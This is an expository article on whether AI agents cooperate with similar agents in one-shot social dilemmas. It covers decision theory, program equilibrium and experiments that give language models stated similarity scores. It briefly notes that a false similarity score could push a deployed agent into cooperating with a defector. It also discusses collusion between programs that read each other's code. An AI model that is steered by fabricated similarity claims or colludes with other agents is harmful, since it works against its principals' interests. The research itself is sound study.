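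But the two calculations treat randomness differently. Under EDT, two copies defect if they know their policy and draw their actions separately. In the similarity model, a player compares whole policies instead of single acts, so separate draws make no difference, and exact copies have b = 1 at any temperature. Kundu and colleagues compare exact copies to one absent-minded player who acts in several places without remembering what they did in the others. An EDT-style switch changes the policy in every place, while a CDT-style switch changes it only in the current one.

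With payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The threshold is the loss divided by the gain, which is one half. Kundu and colleagues also consider versions in which the loss is still 1 but the other player gains 5 or 10, and the threshold falls to one fifth or one tenth. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the threshold.

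With Hofstadter's payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if they differ), the definition gives no single threshold, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 against a cooperator but only by 1 against a defector. Both players defect when b is at most 1/4 and cooperate when it is at least 2/3. Between those values, the equilibrium is to cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), which is 2/3 at b = 1/2.

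### Nearly exact copies

If b is just below 1, the players cannot do much worse than exact copies. Kundu and colleagues prove that in a game with n players, any similarity equilibrium gives each player at most R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) less than the best shared policy would, where R is the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. A player who switches to the best shared policy expects everyone else to follow with probability bⁿ⁻¹, and gets at most R less than that policy's payoff if someone doesn't. If an equilibrium gave a player less than the bound allows, that player would therefore gain by switching.

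In the two-player dilemma R is 3, so at b = 0.95 the bound on the loss is 0.15, or 5% of R. The actual loss is zero, because 0.95 is far above the threshold. With ten players the bound at the same b is 37% of R, so high similarity between each pair guarantees much less in a large group.

For b strictly between 0 and 1, some games have no similarity equilibrium at all. One is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price of 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the dearer seller earns the lower price minus 2. Suppose b is 0.45:

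- If both charge 2, a seller who switches to 5 expects 5 × 0.45 + 0 × 0.55 = 2.25, which beats 2.
- If both charge 5, a seller who switches to 4 expects 4 × 0.45 + 6 × 0.55 = 5.1, which beats 5.

A player also gains by undercutting by 1 from 4 and from 3, and randomising doesn't produce an equilibrium either. The same is true for every b between 2/5 and 1/2, so a player who applies the rule there has no policy it would keep.

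Being very close to an exact copy does not always help. Kundu and colleagues construct a game like rock-paper-scissors in which the payoff is 2 for a win, −2 for a loss and 1 for a tie. Exact copies can settle on any one action and tie every time. But at any similarity b below 1, switching to the action that beats the shared one has an expected payoff of 2 − b, which is more than the 1 from a tie. Randomising is not an equilibrium either, because players tie less often when they randomise, so each would rather pick a single action. The game therefore has no similarity equilibrium when b is below 1, whereas two-player games with two actions, including the prisoner's dilemma, always have one.

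### What "60% similar" means

A player told that its opponent is "60% similar" must interpret the percentage before it can apply the threshold. Kundu and colleagues gave only a percentage in the first wording of their prompts, and the models' reasoning traces showed at least three interpretations: a general resemblance, the chance that the two answers were correlated, and the chance that both players drew their answers from the same probabilities. The final wording specified similarity in how the two players "reason and come to conclusions".

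That still leaves open what the opponent does when it does not reason like the player. In most traces, the model assumed that the opponent would defect, and in a few it assumed that the opponent would do the opposite of what the player did. Let s now be the stated similarity, as a fraction.

If the opponent matches the player with probability s and otherwise defects, the expected payoffs are:

- Cooperate: 2 × s + 0 × (1 − s) = 2s
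- Defect: 1 × s + 1 × (1 − s) = 1

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if s is above 50%. This calculation assumes that a dissimilar opponent defects, but the threshold is the same as long as that opponent's choice doesn't depend on the player's. If a dissimilar opponent cooperates with some fixed probability q, the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting both rise by 2q(1 − s), so the threshold stays at 50%.

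If the opponent matches the player with probability s and otherwise does the opposite, the payoffs are:

- Cooperate: 2 × s + 0 × (1 − s) = 2s
- Defect: 1 × s + 3 × (1 − s) = 3 − 2s

Cooperating now has the higher expected payoff only if 4s is above 3, so similarity must exceed 75%. Defecting yields more than before because an opponent that does the opposite cooperates with a defector. At 60% similarity, a player who makes the first assumption cooperates, because it expects 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. A player who makes the second assumption still expects 1.2 from cooperating but 1.8 from defecting, so it defects. Two models that use the same decision theory could therefore respond differently to the same prompt.

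The second interpretation suits a percentage that measures how often two players choose the same action, since with two actions, a player who doesn't match the other must choose the opposite. But the 75% threshold applies only if the opponent is equally likely to match the player whichever action the player takes. Players who agree often only because they draw their actions separately from the same known policy do not meet that condition.

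### Three players

In a public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a common pool. In Kundu and colleagues' version, each of three players starts with one unit. The game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides the result equally among all three, so each unit contributed gives every player 0.5. A player who contributes alone loses 0.5, but if all three contribute, each ends up with 1.5 instead of 1.

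Suppose that nobody contributes and one player considers starting, with b at one half for each of the others. Both others join with probability only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Kundu and colleagues mention this figure when they discuss why models find the game hard, and it might suggest that players need a higher similarity than in the two-player dilemma. But the other possibilities count as well:

| Others who join | Probability | Change in the player's payoff |
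|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| One | 0.50 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The threshold is again one half, where the gains and losses cancel. Each player who joins adds the same 0.5, so only the average number of joiners matters. That average is 2b, so the player gains if 0.5 × 2b is more than 0.5. This would be true even if the other two always acted together. If the project paid nothing unless all three contributed, the chance that both of the others join would matter directly.

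For n players and a multiplier α, the threshold is (n − α)/(α(n − 1)). With the multiplier still at 1.5, the threshold rises to about 0.63 for ten players and approaches two thirds as the group grows.

### Agents that infer similarity from their own plans

These calculations take the similarity value as given, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that infer it. An ordinary planning agent predicts how the world will respond to each possible act, but doesn't predict its own choice. An embedded agent predicts its own acts too, as part of the same world. It considers many hypotheses about how both players behave. Under each hypothesis the players choose independently in any given round, but the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so its planned act is evidence about the other player's act, as it is for a copy that doesn't know its own policy.

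An example in the paper shows how such agents could come to cooperate. Two identical agents play the dilemma repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round, so neither has a reason to build trust or avoid retaliation. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an identical copy, and assumes that otherwise the other's policy is drawn independently from a pool of policies. With the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, an agent cooperates once it is more than 50% confident that it faces a copy.

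If α is lower than that, both agents begin by defecting, but their matching moves are evidence that they are copies. After each round of mutual defection, each agent's confidence that the other is a copy is α/(α + (1 − α)m), where m is the share of the pool that would have defected in every round so far. Suppose α is 0.2, and m is 0.5 after one round, 0.3 after two and 0.24 after three. Confidence then rises to 33%, 45% and 51%, and both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. If at least a quarter of the pool would defect forever against a defector, agents with an α of 0.2 never cooperate.

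An unrelated opponent that always defects would produce the same first three rounds. The agent would then cooperate in the fourth and get 0. That mismatch would rule out the copy hypothesis, and the agent would go back to defecting.

The starting value of α therefore determines whether these agents cooperate. The paper defends a high value with Occam's razor, since a world with two identical agents has a description about half as long as a world with two different ones. Someone who doubts that shorter descriptions deserve so much more weight could choose a lower value, and the same agents might then defect forever.

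An embedded equilibrium is a set of policies in which each agent does best given its beliefs, including beliefs about how the others' acts vary with its own. Mutual cooperation between twins qualifies. An agent should cooperate if it believes that any rare defection would happen on both sides at once, but defect if it believes that it would defect alone. A record of constant cooperation fits both beliefs, because neither twin has seen what follows a defection. The definition therefore includes a shared assumption about how the agents' policies depend on each other, which may come from nature or from a designer. If the agents instead assume that their choices are independent, the result is a Nash equilibrium, and they defect.

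In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. They report that these agents consistently converge to stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they plan optimally, and they attribute this to similarity inference. The theory suits foundation models because these models predict their own future actions together with what they will observe.

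But cooperation alone cannot show that an agent reasons this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also describes an ordinary planning agent that reasons causally but comes to believe, wrongly, that its own act causes the other player to do the same. This agent converges to cooperation too.

### Why the thresholds do not support EDT

Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium seems to require some EDT-style reasoning. A CDT player can accept that b is 0.99 and still defect, because switching policy would not cause the other player to switch. For a player who already counts correlation as a reason to cooperate, the threshold marks when that reason is strong enough, but it does not show that correlation should count as a reason.

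*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes the stronger claim that EDT-style reasoning is rational for embedded agents. Part of the case is that agents who take similarity into account predict others better, on average, when similarities exist. A causal theorist can accept this and use the better predictions. The dispute is over whether the prediction should change with each act the player considers, and predicting accurately what other players actually do doesn't settle that.

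### Programs that read each other's code

Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate for a reason that a causal theorist accepts. Suppose two people each submit a program to play the dilemma, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither person would gain by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, both people submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each person then gets 2. If one of them submitted a different program instead, the other's program would defect, and the person who switched would get at most 1.

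As Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, this program is fragile because adding a comment to one copy of the code is enough to make the two defect. Critch's alternative, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

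When FairBot plays itself, each program seems to be waiting for the other, and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whom Critch saw try the puzzle all got it wrong at first. In fact both cooperate if the maximum length is large enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a system can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true", it can prove p. The argument runs as follows:

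1. Let p be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. FairBot's code shows that if p has a short enough proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes p true.
3. The system can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it can prove p.
4. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which real programs need. Two programs that share no code will both cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it finds such a proof that the other will.

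In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked this result by computer and settled a related open question. They matched a program like FairBot with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping the two actions everywhere turns each program into the other, so they must play opposite actions. The first program can't be exploited, so it defects, and its mirror image cooperates and gets 0.

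The opponent's program reads the submitted program, so the choice of program affects what the opponent does. A person who follows CDT therefore has an ordinary causal reason to submit FairBot against FairBot, and the argument does not rely on correlation. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, note that this approach "sidesteps" the question of how the agent itself should reason, because it requires only that the designers be rational. A programmer who writes an agent's code before somebody copies it is in a similar position.

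The causal reason to cooperate depends on what each player can see of the other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, studies a case between full access to code and no information, in which each policy receives only a single number for how different the two are. Duclaux and colleagues found in experiments that greater transparency led to more cooperation. They also prove that if each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, and nobody randomises over programs, then the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

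Two users may have no causal reason to have their agents cooperate, even if both know that the agents run on the same model. If neither user can see the other's prompt, either could add an instruction to defect without changing anything the other agent observes. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) might still treat the shared weights as evidence of what the other agent will do.

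## Experiments that tell a model how similar its opponent is

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models treat similarity as a reason to cooperate. Models played the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the prompt gave a score for how similar the opponent's decision-making was to the model's own. Most models defected when the score was low and cooperated when it was high. Some did so even when the prompt explained that the score came from comparing coin tosses.

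### Defection without a similarity signal

Recent models almost always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if the prompt does not mention similarity. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) had six models play this game and three other social dilemmas, in which everyone does better if all cooperate but self-interest leads the players to defect. Each prompt told the model to maximise its own points. The newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, defected in all four games, usually every time. Earlier studies had found that models trained to reason cooperate less, but Gemini 3 Flash defected whether its reasoning was on or off.

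GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the other, a public goods game. It did not seem to have a better argument for cooperating. In some traces it identified one action as dominant but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

The average payoff over all models and games was 0.072, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Tewolde describes this in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* as "essentially the everyone-defects outcome".

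Models defect less uniformly in repeated games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played ten-round games, and their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Players in a repeated game can reward cooperation and punish defection, so even a CDT follower may have reason to cooperate in the early rounds. In the last round, when nobody could punish a defection, Gemini 3 Pro always defected, but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time.

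### Nine models and eleven scores

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B and GPT-4o. In the prompt, they called the actions A0 and A1 instead of "cooperate" and "defect", listed the payoffs and told the model to maximise its total points. They also gave it a similarity signal, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and explained that this measured how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem.

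The prompt also reminded the model that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points, so that the model would not read the signal as an instruction to coordinate. The last sentence of the prompt said that the other agent saw the same information.

Each model gave a probability for each action, and under the rules a random draw would then decide the action. Kundu and colleagues took ten samples at each level of similarity, with temperature set to 1 and reasoning effort set to "low" where they could adjust it. The cooperation rate here is the average probability the model gave to cooperating.

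Because each agent submits a probability, the separate random draws happen only after both have answered. One agent's answer can therefore still be evidence about the other's, as long as the agent doesn't already know what answer it tends to give.

The models responded to the signal in very different ways:

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp switch |
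| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From never to always, with a gradual rise over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two actions at every level and cooperates slightly more as similarity rises |

The first six models in the table reached full cooperation at between 60% and 80% similarity, a little above the theoretical threshold of 50%.

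Ten samples leave a lot of uncertainty about each rate. Kundu and colleagues give a standard error with every rate, and it is zero wherever all ten answers were the same. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that a standard error of zero wrongly suggests certainty in a small sample, and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. If each answer counts as either cooperation or defection, the 95% Wilson interval is 72% to 100% for ten cooperations out of ten, 40% to 89% for seven, and 0% to 28% for none.

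The main patterns hold despite this uncertainty. The six models that switched kept cooperating at the higher scores, so their results rest on several sets of ten. The fall in Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation between 80% and 100% similarity is also too large to be explained by chance, although its true peak could be well above or below 70%.

Given Claude Haiku's pattern, two copies of it could score higher if the prompt understated their similarity. If the prompt correctly gave their similarity as 100%, both would defect and get 1 point each. If it gave 80%, each would cooperate 70% of the time and get 1.7 points on average.

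The choice of models limits the conclusions more than the sample size does. Kundu and colleagues chose models partly to keep costs down, and their only recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic were GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Small models can play very differently from larger ones by the same company. In Affonso's repeated games, two Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, while Anthropic's larger Opus and Sonnet models cooperated about 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time and GPT-5 Mini only 6%. The two recent models that did not follow the common pattern may therefore be poor guides to how their makers' larger models would play.

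### Opposite choices from the same premise

In their reasoning traces, models can agree that the players reason alike and still disagree about what to do. In one sample at 60% similarity, Gemma took 60% to be the chance that the other agent would reach the same conclusion. It calculated that its expected payoff rose with its own probability of cooperating, so it cooperated. In another sample with the same prompt, Gemma reasoned that defection was dominant and that an agent with the same reasoning would notice this too, so both would defect.

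The traces differ in when Gemma used the similarity. In the first, Gemma used it before choosing, to compare what it could expect from each option, much as Hofstadter did. In the second, Gemma chose by dominance and then used the similarity to predict the other agent's choice.

GPT 5.4 mini reasoned from dominance even at 100% similarity. It checked that defecting earned more points against either action and concluded that "Since both players reason the same way, both will choose A1". It predicted that both would get 1 point but did not treat this as a reason to change its answer. A player following CDT would reason this way, and Claude Haiku argued almost the same way at 100%.

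In one trace at 80% similarity, Claude Haiku calculated an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated. The figure of 1.4 is correct only if a dissimilar opponent does the opposite of the player. Under that assumption, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only above 75%. If Claude Haiku often made this assumption, that would help to explain why its cooperation did not peak until 80%. It would not explain the fall at 100%, where the same calculation favours cooperation even more strongly. Perhaps an intermediate percentage prompts the model to calculate an expected payoff, while "100% similar" prompts the textbook argument about two identical rational players.

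The same calculation could also lead to different choices. In two traces at 50% similarity, Kimi calculated that cooperating and defecting had equal expected payoffs. It cooperated in one because mutual cooperation was attainable. It defected in the other because defection had the higher minimum payoff and would be safer if the similarity estimate was slightly wrong.

Other traces include a calculation of the threshold itself. At 40% similarity, Qwen calculated that cooperation would earn more points than defection only above 50%, and defected. Gemini derived the same threshold at 20%, where it defected, and at 60%, where it cooperated. At 60%, Gemini also calculated that cooperating was worth 0.2 points more than defecting regardless of what a dissimilar opponent did, as long as that opponent chose independently.

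To see how common such reasons were, Kundu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, check every trace for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important reason for every model in every condition. Superrational reasoning became steadily more common as the stated similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of traces. Appeals to the players' total welfare were mostly absent. As the similarity score rose, the traces described the other agent first as independent, then as statistically correlated, and finally as predictable.

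The checking model's definition of superrationality included the symmetry between the players, the resulting likelihood that they decide alike, and the use of that likelihood in maximising one's payoff. A checker could apply that label to a trace like GPT 5.4 mini's, which uses the symmetry to predict mutual defection, so the 96% figure is not a count of arguments for cooperating.

The models gave no welfare reasons partly because the prompt told each of them to maximise its own points. The experiment therefore can't show how much weight they would give to the other player's payoff if the prompt left their goals open.

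### Changing the payoffs, the reasoning effort and the wording

If a model weighs similarity against the payoffs, changing the payoffs' relative sizes should change the similarity score at which it starts to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues tested this with Gemini, GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemma, which they also used for most of the later experiments. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10, which keeps their relative sizes the same, made no real difference, as the theory predicts.

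In two other versions, cooperating gave the other player 5 or 10 points instead of 2, which lowers the theoretical threshold to 20% or 10%. One of the paper's figure captions gives the larger increase as 7 points, which would put the threshold at about 11%, but the payoffs in the text (10, 0, 11 and 1) imply an increase of 8 points and a threshold of 10%. The discrepancy affects the prediction only when the score is 10%.

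Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma moved in the predicted direction, now cooperating nearly every time once the score reached between 10% and 30%. Claude Haiku cooperated more than before at low scores, but its cooperation still declined at the highest scores. GPT 5.4 mini continued to defect.

This is the best evidence that some of the models were weighing expected payoffs. A model that treated a high percentage only as a cue to cooperate would have had no reason to switch earlier. A model that cares about the other player might also switch earlier when that player stands to gain more, but total welfare seldom comes up in the traces.

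Another version replaced the payoff numbers with a ranking of the four outcomes from best to worst for each player. Many different payoffs fit the same ranking, so it does not determine a threshold. The models still followed roughly the same pattern because, as their traces show, they usually made up payoffs to fit the ranking, and these were usually the standard ones or a scaled version of them. However, they cooperated much less around the switching point.

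More reasoning brought Gemini closer to the theory. Kundu and colleagues ran it at four settings, from no reasoning to high effort. At high effort, it switched sharply from defecting below 50% similarity to cooperating above it. Cooperation rose most gradually at low effort, the setting used in the main experiment, so limited reasoning may explain some of the gradual rise there. They did not repeat this test with the other models, and more reasoning could just as well strengthen GPT 5.4 mini's reliance on its dominance argument.

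Some models played differently when the same information was worded differently. Kundu and colleagues replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and reversed the percentage, so that an opponent who had been 70% similar was now 30% different. Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini behaved much as before, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. But Gemma now cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku defected at every level. A model that calculates should play the same way under either wording, so this result weakens the case that Gemma's sharp switch in the original experiment came from a calculation.

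Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, though they defected when the prompt did not mention similarity. They may have responded as if the missing score were high, or the mention of similarity alone may have prompted them to cooperate.

### More players and other games

Similarity had a weaker effect in a public goods game with three players. Gemini still cooperated at high rates at 60% similarity and above. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Gemma cooperated only at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. The theoretical threshold is 50% in this game too, so the formal model does not predict the drop in cooperation. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to reason about more than one other agent.

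The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, also gave mixed results. Gemini's choices were much the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, but DeepSeek mostly defected at 100% similarity, where the case for cooperating is strongest. Gemma chose the cooperative price only at 100%, and then about 60% of the time. GPT 5.4 mini's choices again didn't depend on the similarity score, but it chose the lowest price only 50% to 70% of the time. Its choices seemed to fit a strategy of slightly undercutting the other seller better than the usual argument for going down to the lowest price.

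In two other games, low similarity scores had more influence than high ones. In Stag Hunt, each player gets 5 if both hunt a stag, a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, and a player who hunts a hare always gets 3. Models already hunt the stag most of the time without a similarity score, because it is the best choice if the other player does too. A low score made them more cautious, presumably because it made the other player's choice harder to predict.

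The other game was Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to give way. Without a similarity score, the models mostly gave way with 90% probability, which is the usual game-theoretic solution for a symmetric pair. Almost any similarity score made them give way more often, usually every time.

At 0%, however, Gemini gave way only 70% of the time and Gemma never did. One reason given in the traces was that a completely different driver would not choose the same action, so driving straight on was safe. Here the models took "0% similar" to mean that the other player would do the opposite, whereas in most prisoner's dilemma traces they assumed that a dissimilar opponent would defect.

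### Scores from coin tosses and die rolls

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it helps predict how the opponent will choose in this game. Kundu and colleagues therefore varied the stated source of the scores. The prompt told the model that both agents had completed a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), described the benchmark with sample questions, and asked the model to think hard about how much it mattered for the decision. The experimenters again set the percentages themselves, from 0% to 100%.

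Seven of the benchmarks were published tests covering expert knowledge, Newcomb-like problems, moral dilemmas, personality and everyday interests (for example, how much the agent would like to drive a bus). Kundu and colleagues added three more. One, which should have been highly relevant, compared how two agents chose in the similarity experiment itself. The other two should have been irrelevant. In these, an outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score was the share of results that matched.

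The source of the score made little difference. Models began cooperating at slightly lower scores when the source was the similarity experiment, the Newcomb-like problems or the expert test, but most of their behaviour was the same as without a source. The exception was Claude Haiku, whose cooperation had fallen at the highest scores when the prompt gave no source. With a source, its cooperation rose steadily with the score and was high from 60% upwards. Adding a description of a benchmark, even an irrelevant one, changed Haiku's behaviour more than switching between benchmarks did.

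Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated in response to scores from coins and dice too. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored those scores, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to superstition and mention research in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

The prompt's wording may partly explain why models cooperated. After describing the coin tosses, it still stated that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to the model's own, and that this percentage was how similarly the two reason. A model that cooperated may have believed that statement instead of working out that coin tosses couldn't support it. At 100%, a careful player might also suspect that the two sequences were not separate, since separate sequences of 100 fair tosses would match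 completely about once in 10³⁰ attempts, but even a shared coin would not show that the agents reasoned alike.

Whether the models were credulous or superstitious, their cooperation in these conditions was not based on good evidence about the opponent. Tewolde concludes that cooperation from similarity signals can be "poorly grounded". Such cooperation is also a practical risk, because someone could give a deployed agent a false similarity score to make it cooperate with an opponent that will defect.

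### Measured similarity and the payoffs it produced

Kundu and colleagues also measured how similar the five models were to one another, then told them the resulting scores and had them play each other. In the experiments described above, the percentage did not describe any real opponent. To measure similarity, they used 150 questions from each of four benchmarks: the Newcomb-like problems, TRAIT (a personality test), MoralChoice (a set of moral dilemmas) and Humanity's Last Exam (a test of expert knowledge).

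One kind of similarity score was based on how often two models gave the same answer. For the other kind, one model read a second model's answers, reasoning or both, and estimated its own similarity to that model. It was not shown its own answers or told that the estimate would later appear in a game. During the game, each model received only the score.

Nearly all the scores were between 62% and 99%. The exception was agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models' answers often differed. Models that read each other's reasoning on that exam still judged themselves to be very similar, though their estimates were lower when they saw only the answers. The estimates depended more on which model was judging than on which model it judged.

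The agreement scores are also hard to compare. According to the prompts, two agents answering at random would agree on about 49% of the MoralChoice questions, 34% of the Newcomb-like problems, 25% of the personality questions and almost none of the exam questions. Some of the moral questions are very easy, such as whether a surgeon should follow procedure or make a critical mistake. High agreement on them is weak evidence that two models will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma.

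The table shows the average payoff when the models played with each kind of score. Mutual defection would give 1 and mutual cooperation 2.

| Benchmark | Agreement between answers | Estimate from answers | Estimate from reasoning | Estimate from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| TRAIT | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| MoralChoice | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
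| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.57 | 1.62 |

With these payoffs, the average is 1 plus the overall cooperation rate, so the highest average, 1.80, corresponds to a cooperation rate of 80%. Five models that play equally often would reach that average if four always cooperated and one always defected. The average therefore does not show whether the cooperators did well. When a model defects against a cooperator, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets 0, which still averages 1.5.

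The lowest figure, 1.02, came from the only clearly low score. The models defected almost every time in response to it, although getting the same expert questions wrong in different ways doesn't indicate that two models will choose differently in a simple game. This poorly chosen measure prevented cooperation, the opposite of what happened in the coin experiment, where a meaningless measure led models to cooperate.

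Kundu and colleagues compare these results with the mechanisms in *CoopEval*, which change the game so that even selfish players have a reason to cooperate. On the scale from 0 to 1, Tewolde and colleagues found an average of 0.80 when players could sign contracts that paid them for certain actions, 0.70 when they could let a mediator act for them, and 0.59 when the same players played repeatedly. Agreement scores from the moral and personality tests produced about 0.72, just above mediation. The most successful estimates did as well as contracts, and the least successful did worse than repeated play.

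This ranking probably places similarity too high. The *CoopEval* averages cover four games, while the similarity results come only from the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which Tewolde and colleagues' models did best. Kundu and colleagues call the comparison rough, since the two studies also tested different models.

Models that are actually similar may cooperate more even when nobody tells them they are similar. Potter and colleagues had 276 pairs of models play eight games and found that pairs whose internal activity was more alike cooperated significantly more. The link remained after they controlled for other factors, such as differences in performance. But two similar models might cooperate simply because both have learned cooperative habits, without either treating the similarity as a reason. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the agents could infer how alike they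 were from records of earlier play, so they did not have to trust a stated percentage.

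## Whether models respond to shared identity, concern for the other or shared reasoning

A model may cooperate with its copy in a one-shot dilemma because it reasons from their similarity, as EDT and FDT recommend. It may also cooperate because it cares how the other player does, or because it favours any player with its own name. Either of these last two motives could lead a model that follows CDT to cooperate, so a high cooperation rate between copies is weak evidence about decision theory until researchers have ruled out both.

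### Caring about the other player's payoff

Experimenters can put points in a prompt, but they can't be sure that a model wants only its own points. Suppose that a player values each point the other player gets as much as w points of its own. With the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, the four outcomes are then worth this much to the player:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
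| **Player cooperates** | 2 + 2w | 3w |
| **Player defects** | 3 | 1 + w |

In both columns, cooperating is worth 2w − 1 more than defecting. If w is above one half, cooperation is therefore the dominant action, and CDT recommends it, as EDT and FDT do, whatever the player believes about how the other reasons. At w = 0.6, for example, cooperating is worth 3.2 and defecting 3 if the other player cooperates, and cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.6 if the other defects.

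The similarity threshold in this game is also one half, because both thresholds come from the same calculation. A player who cooperates gives up 1 point and gives the other player 2. A player who cares about the other multiplies the 2 points it gives by w. A player who reasons from similarity multiplies the 2 points it expects to receive by b, the chance that the other player follows its switch. Both compare the result with the 1 point they give up, so each threshold is the points given up divided by the points gained.

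Changing the payoffs moves both thresholds together. When Kundu and colleagues raised the other player's gain, three models began cooperating at lower similarity scores. They may have been weighing the chance that their opponent would make the same choice. They may also have cared more about opponents who resembled them.

Both motives lead to the same choices even under Hofstadter's payoffs, which have no single threshold. Players who care about each other defect if w is below 1/4 and cooperate if it is above 2/3. In between, if both use the same policy, they cooperate in equilibrium with probability (4w − 1)/(1 + w), which is the formula for the similarity equilibrium with w in place of b.

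Stag Hunt can separate concern for the other player from the expectation that the other will choose the same way. Each player gets 5 if they hunt the stag together, and a player who hunts a hare always gets 3. If both are hunting hares, a player who switches to the stag alone loses 3 without changing the other's payoff, so no amount of concern for the other justifies the switch. A player who expects the other to switch too with probability b gets 5b on average from switching, which is more than 3 if b is above 0.6. But Kundu and colleagues' models already hunted the stag most of the time, so a high similarity score had little room to change their play.

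### Revealing the other player's move

An experimenter can also separate the motives by telling the player the other's move before it chooses. If w is above one half, the player should still cooperate, because cooperation is dominant. Under EDT, a selfish player should defect, because its choice is no longer evidence about a move it already knows. FDT's advice here is less straightforward and can differ from EDT's.

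In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky compared how often people cooperated when they knew the other player's move and when they didn't. Participants cooperated 3% of the time after learning that the other player had defected, 16% after learning that the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. People who cared enough about the other player to prefer cooperating whatever the other did would have cooperated in all three cases, so such concern can explain only a small part of the 37%.

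Shafir and Tversky suggested that people who don't yet know the other player's move act as though their own choice could influence it, without quite believing that it can. That resembles Hofstadter's argument, although these players were not twins and had little reason to expect a stranger to match them. Running the same test on two copies of a model would take only one more sentence in the prompt.

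### A stranger who chooses alike

Unlike an ordinary opponent, a copy shares the model's identity and is likely to make the same choice. An experimenter can separate these two factors by describing an opponent that is not the model but whose choices are correlated with the model's. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game-theoretic scenarios. They found that the models cooperated as much with a correlated stranger as with a correlated copy of themselves. They conclude that models that seem to be responding to self-recognition are really responding to an inferred correlation between policies.

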